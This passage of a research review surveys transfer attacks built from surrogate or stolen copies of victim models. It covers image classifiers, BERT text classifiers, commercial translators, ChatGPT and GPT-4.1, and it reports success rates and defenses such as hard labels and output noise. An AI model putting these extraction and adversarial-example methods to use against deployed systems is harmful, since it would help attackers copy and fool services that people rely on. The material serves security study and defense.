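*Defense That Attacks* compared robust surrogates with ordinary ones of the same four designs. Fenaux and colleagues made a similar comparison in another part of their study, but without matching the designs. The table gives the victims' error rates, including mistakes they would have made without an attack. The defended surrogate in the last two rows is the one with middling robustness.

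| Study, dataset and $\varepsilon$ | Ordinary victims, ordinary surrogate | Ordinary victims, defended surrogate | Defended victims, ordinary surrogate | Defended victims, defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Defense That Attacks*, ImageNet, 16/255 | 67.1% | 73.4% | 51.9% | 86.8% |
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 77.4% | 26.8% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255 | 57.4% | 32.4% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

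Without an attack, the ordinary victims misclassified 22%, 6% and 24% of the images in the three rows, and the defended victims misclassified 36%, 12% and 28%. In both studies, a defended surrogate works better against defended victims. The results conflict only for ordinary victims, where defended surrogates have a small advantage in the first row but are far behind in the other two.

One likely reason is the size of the attack, since a limit of 16/255 leaves room for the large, smooth changes that attacks on a robust surrogate produce. Another is how strongly the surrogates were trained to resist attacks. Those in *Defense That Attacks* were only mildly robust, having trained on changes of at most 2/255, whereas Fenaux and colleagues took theirs from a public collection of strong defenses. The attack methods also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each factor contributed.

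The two-dimensional example shows how attack size alone could reverse the result. Ordinary training there leaves a model's weight on $x_2$ at its random starting value, but adversarial training pushes it to zero, because the weight doesn't improve accuracy on the data and an attacker can exploit it. A robust surrogate's score is then $x_1$. Suppose an ordinary surrogate's score is equally likely to be $x_1 + x_2$ or $x_1 - x_2$, and each attack starts from $(1, 0)$. The attack works if it makes the victim's score negative.

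| Surrogate's score | Ordinary victim ($x_1 + 2x_2$), step of 0.8 | Ordinary victim, step of 1.1 | Robust victim ($x_1$), step of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | −0.70 | −1.33 | 0.22 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 1.57 | 1.78 | 0.22 |
| $x_1$ (robust) | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With the shorter step, an ordinary surrogate fools the ordinary victim half the time and the robust surrogate never does. With the longer step, the robust surrogate always succeeds, while the ordinary ones still succeed only half the time. Against the robust victim, only the robust surrogate works, because part of the others' step is in a direction that doesn't affect the victim's output.

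In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang and colleagues also found that a robust surrogate did well at $\varepsilon = 16/255$. With the same simple attack, examples from a robust Swin-B transformer fooled an ordinary ViT-B 71.4% of the time, compared with 3.0% for examples from an ordinary ResNet-50. The two surrogates have different architectures, so robustness may explain only part of this gap. As noted earlier, the researchers distrust untargeted results at this $\varepsilon$.

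Results in *Defense That Attacks* suggest when an attacker might prefer a robust surrogate. Against ordinary victims, the robust version of a surrogate did better than the ordinary version in 27 of 32 pairings. Three of the five exceptions paired models from the same family, such as DenseNet121 against DenseNet201. The advantage was largest when a convolutional surrogate attacked a vision transformer. Adversarial examples from a robust DenseNet121 cut ViT-B/16's accuracy to 34.60%, while those from an ordinary DenseNet121 cut it to 53.05%.

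That robust DenseNet121 classified only 63.51% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 83.80% for ViT-B/16. This gap means the two models can agree on at most about 80% of images. Adversarial training generally lowered accuracy in this study, so the robust surrogate was probably less faithful than the standard one, yet it was clearly the better attacker. Robust surrogates therefore seem most useful when the attacker can use a large $\varepsilon$ and doesn't know the victim's architecture family.

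### Matching the victim's robustness

With a small $\varepsilon$, it matters more whether the surrogate and victim are alike in robustness. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked ImageNet models at $\varepsilon = 4/255$. For most attacks, they used an ordinary and a robust version of WideResNet-101-2 as surrogates. Attacks on an ordinary ResNet50 succeeded 35 percentage points more often on average with ordinary surrogates than with robust ones. Against robust victims, robust surrogates did better by about 6 points.

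The gain on robust victims is small in absolute terms but large relative to the starting point. One attack's success rate against a highly robust Swin-L rose from 0.53% with the ordinary surrogate to 8.16% with the robust one. Djilani and colleagues also found that robust victims' gradients aligned better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different.

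Wang and colleagues tested whether sharing an architecture could make up for a difference in robustness. They used a perturbation limit of 4/255 and only images that every model classified correctly before the attack. Examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 0.4% of the time, while examples from a robust Swin-B, which has a quite different architecture, fooled the robust ResNet-50 7.0% of the time. Examples from the robust ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time.

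They attribute the transfer between robust models to the models' sensitivity to similar pixel changes. To measure this, they reduced each model's gradient to a map showing whether the gradient for each pixel value was positive, negative or too small to matter. The maps of robust classifiers partly agreed with one another, while those of ordinary classifiers had almost nothing in common with each other or with the robust ones.

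The shared weakness is limited, however. Attacks transferred between different robust classifiers only 5.8% of the time on average, whereas a direct attack on the robust ResNet-50 succeeded 32.2% of the time. The paper's headline figure of 80.4% is for purifiers, a different kind of defense that tries to clean an image before it is classified. In those tests, the surrogate and the victim used the same ResNet-50 to classify the cleaned images, so the figure doesn't measure transfer between separate classifiers.

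An attacker can also undo a surrogate's robustness. LGV, one of the nine attacks that Fenaux and colleagues tested, first trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate. With the moderately robust surrogate, LGV raised the error rate of ordinary CIFAR-10 victims to 91.89%, while the other eight attacks reached at most 29.82%. The researchers think the extra training removed the surrogate's robustness.

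The attacker has to know or guess whether the owner defended the victim model in order to match it. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to calculate how much an owner loses by revealing this, and found a loss of at most 1.04 percentage points of accuracy under attack for any combination of attack and dataset. The loss is small because the owner is usually better off with a defended model anyway, and an attacker can work that out.

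### Copying an adversarially trained victim

An attacker might expect a surrogate trained on a defended victim's answers to match the victim's robustness automatically. The evidence on this comes from extraction studies, which train surrogates this way but focus on the copy's accuracy, agreement with the victim and robustness.

Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, found that adversarially trained image classifiers were easier to copy than ordinary ones. Compared with copies of ordinary classifiers, copies of adversarially trained ones reached up to 1.2 times the accuracy and agreement with the original, using less than three-quarters as many queries. They also classified adversarial examples more accurately, so some of the original's robustness carried over.

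Li, Xu and colleagues found in *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples* that very little robustness carries over when the attacker submits only unaltered images. They used a ResNet18 surrogate and about 5,000 images to copy an adversarially trained ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 that returned hard labels. The copies had high accuracy on ordinary images but almost none under a 20-step attack. This is compatible with Khaled and colleagues' finding, because a copy of an adversarially trained model can be more robust than a copy of an ordinary one and still be easy to fool.

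In the two-dimensional example, a copy trained on queries from the line would also reach 100% fidelity without gaining the victim's robustness, because those queries leave the copy's weight on $x_2$ at its starting value.

Queries near the decision boundary preserve more of the original's robustness. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, a copy trained on unaltered images reached 74.12% accuracy on ordinary images and 3.22% under attack. A copy trained with Papernot and colleagues' boundary queries reached 63.96% and 13.24%. Li and colleagues then designed queries to which the copy assigns nearly equal probability for every class. On CIFAR-10, these improved on Papernot and colleagues' method by up to 8 percentage points on ordinary images and 13 under attack.

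Li and colleagues also tried labeling ordinary images with the victim's answers and then training the copies adversarially on them. The copies lost accuracy on ordinary images, and their robustness declined as training continued, which they blame on having too few images.

These measurements cover only the copy's own robustness, so conclusions about transfer have to draw on the experiments with independently trained models. Those experiments suggest that a copy made from unaltered images would be a poor surrogate for its victim at a small $\varepsilon$, because the copy would be an ordinary model and the victim a robust one. A public robust model trained without the victim's answers might do better, even if it agrees with the victim less often.

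The 1.31% transfer rate from an undefended surrogate to Papernot and colleagues' most strongly trained digit classifier also suggests this. They didn't try a robust surrogate, so the low rate could be due to the victim's strength as much as the mismatch between the two models.

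## Do the same factors matter for text models?

Text can't be changed as slightly as an image, where an attacker can brighten a pixel by one step in 255. The smallest edit to text adds, removes or replaces a character, and a reader can see it. Nizar and Kobren (2020), in *Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks*, note that imperceptible changes to a sentence are impossible, so researchers usually look for edits that keep its meaning.

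Whether an edit keeps the meaning depends on the task. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, found word swaps that fooled all 63 of their news classifiers, and one of them turned "President Bush" into "Chairman Bush". That swap keeps the story's topic but changes its correct translation. Text research also lacks a common measure like $\varepsilon$. Some papers limit the share of words that may change, some limit a similarity score and some state no limit, so their transfer rates are hard to compare.

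### How gradients rank the edits

A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. The attacker can compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to an embedding, but can't move along it freely, because most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any token. The gradient can only estimate how much each possible swap would raise the loss. If $e$ is the current token's embedding and $e'$ the replacement's, the estimate is

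$$(e' - e) \cdot \nabla_e J_S$$

Suppose the current word has the embedding $(1, 0)$ and the gradient there is $(0.5, -1)$. A replacement at $(1.2, -0.3)$ scores 0.4 and one at $(0.4, -0.2)$ scores −0.1, so the attacker tries the first.

This is the same linear approximation as for images, except that the attacker can't make it more accurate by taking a smaller step. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) therefore use it only to shortlist 50 tokens for each position, then run the surrogate on each token. They found that shortlisting at least 10 tokens was critical.

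Gradient alignment is also harder to define for text. Two models may split the same sentence into different tokens and give them unrelated embeddings, in which case their gradients have no common coordinates. For an attack to transfer, the edits that rank highly on the surrogate must also damage the victim's predictions.

### Copying BERT classifiers

*Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) reports the most detailed experiment on stolen text classifiers. BERT is a language model that Google pretrained on a large body of text and released publicly. The researchers trained it further on four datasets to make four victims that returned probabilities. The surrogates also started from public BERT weights.

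The attacker knew the general subject but had none of the victim's training texts. For AG News, the queries were news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and for the other three they were Amazon reviews. The smaller query budget equaled the size of the victim's training set, and the larger was five times that.

| Dataset and task | Smaller budget | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy, smaller / larger budget | Transfer, smaller / larger budget |
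|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP-US: sentiment of Trustpilot reviews | 22,142 | 85.5% | 85.3% / 85.8% | 48.6% / 47.3% |
| Yelp: positive or negative reviews | 520,000 | 95.6% | 94.1% / 95.0% | 35.5% / 43.3% |
| AG News: four news topics | 112,000 | 94.5% | 90.5% / 92.3% | 47.5% / 53.6% |
| Blog: ten blog topics | 7,098 | 97.1% | 88.2% / 92.8% | 64.9% / 76.5% |

At Google's prices, the smaller budget would have cost between $7.10 for Blog and $520 for Yelp.

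To make an adversarial example, the researchers found the tokens with the largest gradients on the surrogate and put typos in them. The typos were inserted, deleted or swapped characters, wrong keystrokes, misspellings based on a word's sound ("agg" for "egg") and common misspellings.

The study reports the surrogates' accuracy but not their fidelity. By the limits given earlier, the first Blog surrogate's fidelity must have been between 85.3% and 91.1%. The paper also doesn't specify whether its transfer rates exclude texts the victim already misclassified. Such texts make up 14.5% of the TP-US test set but only 2.9% of Blog's. Some of these apparent errors may be due to faulty labels, since the sentiment labels come from reviewers' ratings.

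He and colleagues don't report checking whether people would still give the altered texts their original labels. They also didn't test random typos, which would have shown how much of the transfer comes from general damage to the text.

The researchers compared their method with three others, DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler, which find important words without using gradients. With the smaller budget, adversarial examples from these three methods transferred between 16.1% and 27.5% of the time on the first three datasets and between 34.7% and 52.9% on Blog. The researchers' own gradient-guided typos transferred more often on every dataset at both budgets, which they take as evidence that extraction makes the victim more vulnerable.

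The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. The other three methods' results also change with the number of queries used to train the surrogate, so the researchers evidently ran those methods on the surrogate too. The comparison shows which attack transfers best from a stolen copy, but it doesn't test how well any of them would work without one. The methods also make different kinds of edits, and the paper doesn't report how many words each one changed.

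### More queries and better queries

Using five times as many queries raised transfer on Blog from 64.9% to 76.5%, but transfer on TP-US fell from 48.6% to 47.3%. If the researchers altered the whole TP-US test set, a drop that small could easily be chance. The other three attack methods also transferred better with more queries on Yelp, AG News and Blog, and none improved on TP-US. TextFooler gained the most, rising from 34.7% to 64.4% on Blog.

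A likely reason is that the first TP-US surrogate was already almost as accurate as its victim, while the first Blog surrogate was 8.9 points behind. Blog also had the smallest query budgets. Even its larger one, about 35,000 queries, was less than a third of the smaller budget for AG News. But every surrogate trained for four passes through its data, so five times the queries also meant five times the training steps, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

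The source of the queries also affected accuracy. With about 710 queries, a Blog surrogate reached 36.83% accuracy using reviews and 18.04% using news. The attacker may not need real sentences, since *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* found that random sequences of words, with some adjustments for each task, work as queries for copying BERT models.

Nizar and Kobren tested how the choice of queries affects transfer. Their victim was a BERT model that answers a question by marking a phrase in a paragraph. They built two surrogates with the same number of queries, pairing nonsensical questions with Wikipedia paragraphs for one and with random words for the other. The F1 score, which measures the word overlap between a model's answers and the correct ones, was 83.6 for the Wikipedia surrogate, 75.8 for the random-word surrogate and 89.9 for the victim.

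The attack adds ten distracting words to the end of the paragraph and keeps changing them until the surrogate fails. The experiments tested two rules for when to stop. The table gives the victim's F1 score under attack, so a lower score means better transfer.

| When the attack stops | Wikipedia surrogate | Random-word surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate's top answer is wrong | 68.3 | 76.1 |
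| Several of its top answers are all wrong | 42.4 | 52.2 |

Better queries lowered the victim's score by 8 to 10 points, but the stricter stopping rule lowered it by 24 to 26. Under the looser rule, the attack reduced the surrogates' scores to below 10, but much of that drop didn't transfer to the victim. The attack stopped as soon as it found a weakness in the surrogate, whether or not the victim shared it.

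This study also includes an attack that needs no surrogate. It uses fixed rules to turn the question into a misleading statement, then adds the statement to the paragraph, which lowers the victim's score to 53.2. Attacks built on the copy made from random words barely beat this with the stricter stopping rule, and attacks built on either copy did worse with the looser one. Extraction gave a clear advantage only when the attacker had both better queries and the stricter rule.

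### Labels, temperature and noise

He and colleagues varied the victims' answers to test possible defenses, using the smaller query budget. One defense changes the temperature $\tau$, which makes the probabilities sharper or softer:

$$p_k' = \frac{p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose the original probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.99, 0.01 and 0.0001, while a temperature of 5 softens them to 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the output becomes a hard label. The most likely class stays the same, so the defense doesn't reduce the victim's accuracy. The other defense adds random noise to the probabilities, which can change the most likely class.

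| Victim's answers | TP-US transfer | Yelp transfer | AG News transfer | Blog transfer | Loss of victim's accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 48.6% | 35.5% | 47.5% | 64.9% | None |
| Hard labels | 40.2% | 21.6% | 33.0% | 51.4% | None |
| Temperature 0.5 | 50.9% | 20.6% | 33.1% | 61.5% | None |
| Temperature 5 | 58.7% | 36.1% | 53.3% | 66.7% | None |
| Noise level 0.05 | 55.0% | 29.2% | 40.3% | 64.0% | 0 to 0.9 |
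| Noise level 0.2 | 49.7% | 25.4% | 35.4% | 52.2% | 0.1 to 1.7 |
| Noise level 0.5 | 28.3% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 32.8% | 7.8 to 34.9 |

Hard labels reduced transfer by 8 to 15 percentage points but barely affected the surrogates' accuracy. On AG News, transfer fell from 47.5% to 33.0%, while accuracy fell only from 90.5% to 90.0%. An owner who measured only the accuracy of stolen copies would conclude that hiding the probabilities does almost nothing. Juuti and colleagues found a similar contrast between agreement and transfer in their image experiments.

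The temperature results suggest that lost information is only part of the explanation. An attacker who knows $\tau$ can reverse the formula and recover the original probabilities, apart from rounding. But sharpened probabilities reduced transfer on Yelp and AG News about as much as hard labels did, and softened ones increased it on all four datasets, which makes softening a poor defense. Training on softer targets apparently improves transfer even when they contain nothing new about the victim. Sharpening had little effect on TP-US and Blog, though, so the benefit varies with the task.

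The strongest noise reduced transfer most, but it also made the victims much less accurate. The Blog victim's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 62.2%, while the surrogate trained on its noisy answers reached 81.8%, probably because the noise partly averaged out over thousands of queries. The transfer rates at this noise level are also hard to interpret. The noisy TP-US victim misclassified 36.8% of ordinary reviews but reportedly only 28.3% of the altered ones, so the researchers may have tested transfer with the noise switched off.

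Hard labels were a better defense than the moderate noise level on every dataset and did not reduce accuracy, but at least a fifth of the adversarial examples still worked.

### Architecture and tokenization

He and colleagues also varied the models' architectures on AG News, again with the smaller budget. BERT comes in two sizes, base and large.

| Victim | BERT-base surrogate | BERT-large surrogate |
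|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | **47.5%** | 37.2% |
| BERT-large | 42.7% | **59.3%** |

The matching surrogate did better against both victims. Matching gave an average benefit of about 13.5 points, by the same calculation used earlier for image networks, which cancels out a surrogate's general strength and a victim's general weakness. The four surrogates' accuracies were between 89.9% and 91.0%.

The researchers then used BERT-base surrogates against victims from two other families. Transfer was 36.4% for RoBERTa-base, 27.7% for RoBERTa-large, 34.4% for XLNet-base and 32.7% for XLNet-large. The surrogates' accuracy did not predict the low transfer, since the surrogate of RoBERTa-large reached 89.7%, less than a point below the surrogate of BERT-base.

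These victims may have been harder to fool. The study includes no RoBERTa or XLNet surrogates, so the calculation that cancels out such differences isn't possible here. Shared pretraining is another possible cause, as it was for image models.

Tokenization may matter too. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet split words differently, so a typo that breaks a word into unhelpful pieces for one model may do less harm to another. Yuan and colleagues measured this effect with classifiers trained on true labels. For each victim, they first measured the transfer rate from a second copy of the same model that started from different random weights. They then changed one property of the surrogate at a time and measured how far transfer fell below that baseline.

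| Property that differed | Drop with a greedy search for synonyms | Drop with a genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 points | 3.0 points |
| Architecture | 19.7 points | 1.8 points |
| Type of word embedding | 8.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Number of layers | 6.6 points | 1.3 points |

These figures are for AG News. The order was the same with both search methods and on a set of movie reviews, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the search method.

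They also found that models pretrained on more text were harder to fool with examples from models pretrained on less. RoBERTa had more pretraining data than BERT, which could partly explain its low transfer rates. Tokenization can't explain the difference between BERT-base and BERT-large, because both split words the same way.

### Imitating translation services

A translation service returns only a sentence, so an attacker copying it doesn't see any probabilities. Wallace and colleagues measured how similar a copy's translations were to the victim's using BLEU, which scores the overlap in word sequences from 0 to 100. This similarity serves as the measure of fidelity here.

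The researchers first copied translators they had trained themselves. A copy with the victim's architecture, a Transformer, scored 69.7 for similarity to the victim. A convolutional copy scored 66.2, or 63.2 when its queries also came from a different kind of text. Two Transformers trained separately on the same data scored 62.1 against each other, slightly lower than even that last copy. Mismatched architectures therefore did little to prevent imitation, but the researchers didn't test whether adversarial examples transferred between these mismatched pairs.

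Researchers trained English-to-German copies of three commercial translation services on the services' translations of about 4.5 million sentences, then tested whether attacks that fooled the copies also fooled the services. One attack edits a sentence so that a word in the translation becomes its opposite. The other turns the sentence into gibberish without changing its translation. The transfer rates count only attacks that worked on the copy.

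| Service | Copy's similarity to the service (BLEU) | Transfer, opposite meaning | Transfer, gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 65.6 | 22.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 67.7 | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 69.0 | 23.0% | 11.0% |

The more similar a copy was to the original service, the less well its gibberish transferred. But three services and 200 sentences are too few to show that closer copies are worse for an attacker, and some services may also be easier to fool than others.

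The study also compared the copy with a translator that had the same architecture and learned from the same English sentences, but with human translations instead of Google's. This second translator's adversarial examples fooled Google 8.8% of the time, about half the copy's rate. Wallace and colleagues don't say which attack they used, but the copy's gibberish attack succeeded 17.5% of the time, which fits. The comparison is close to the controlled test that the image studies lacked, and it suggests that learning from the victim's answers roughly doubled transfer.

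Other attacks added the same words to every sentence. Appending the German word "Siehe" ("see") seven times made Systran's translations almost unrelated to its original ones, with a BLEU score of 5.46. Two sets of seven random tokens gave scores of 62.2 and 58.8, so adding seven tokens can't by itself explain the drop. Another attack changed "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help, and Google translated it as "22°C". The edit changes the meaning slightly, but the translation is plainly wrong.

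As a defense, the researchers had the victim, one of their own translation models, return alternative translations chosen to mislead the copy's training. In this test, similarity and transfer fell together as the defense was strengthened. Over three increasing strengths, the copy's similarity to the victim fell from 69.7 to 63.9, 57.8 and 53.5, and gibberish transfer fell from 38% to 32.5%, 29.5% and 27.0%. Even at the strongest setting, transfer was well above the 11.5% between two Transformers trained on separate halves of the data. The defense also made the victim's translations slightly worse and required it to generate 100 alternatives for each sentence.

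Translation attacks that don't use a copy also tend to transfer poorly. *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation using Paraphrase* (2022) tested eight systems and found that attacks that succeeded on one seldom worked on another, although attacks built on several systems at once showed promise.

### Large language models

Few studies have both copied a large language model and tested whether attacks transfer from the copy to the original. In *Model Leeching*, Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023) spent $50 copying ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's ability to answer questions about a paragraph. Their best copy gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT 73% of the time. An existing attack, which adds a false sentence to the paragraph, fooled ChatGPT 26% of the time. Choosing the variants of this attack that worked best on the copy increased success by 26% on the copy and 11% on ChatGPT. The researchers also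 trained similar models on the true answers but don't report testing variants chosen with those models, so it's unclear how much of the gain required copying ChatGPT.

A more recent attack, described in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), uses far fewer queries. The researchers obtain the victim model's labels for just 50 of the texts they intend to attack. They sort the texts and labels into three groups, train a small surrogate to predict the group, and use the surrogate to choose which synonyms to substitute into the texts. With one attempt per text, the attack changed GPT-4.1's label 50.3% of the time on Twitter messages sorted by emotion and 50.8% on movie reviews. The rates for GPT-4o were 40.8% and 32.0%.

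When the researchers replaced this surrogate with independently trained models, success fell by an average of 22.95%. This suggests that the victim's answers matter, but in the tests on the GPT models the replacement was Claude, a very different kind of surrogate. The review task also separates "negative" from "very negative", so a small shift in tone can count as a success. The study doesn't report fidelity, which would be hard to define because the surrogate predicts three broad groups instead of the victim's labels.

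Other recent work studies either model copying or adversarial attacks, but not both together. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares six ways of copying language models from their text answers. It evaluates the copies' abilities, how closely they behave like the victim and whether an owner could trace them, but not whether their adversarial examples fool the victim. *Q-FAKER* (2025) attacks text classifiers with a surrogate that isn't trained on the victim's answers.

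*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes transfer attacks on text as underexplored and also uses only independently trained surrogates. It combines four classifiers, replaces at most 15% of a text's words with synonyms and submits up to ten versions. On 100 Yelp reviews, the attack fooled Google Cloud's sentiment classifier 75.3% of the time and Alibaba's 64.1%. These rates aren't comparable with those of He and colleagues, because ten attempts make success much easier than one, but they show that an attacker can fool commercial text classifiers without first copying them.
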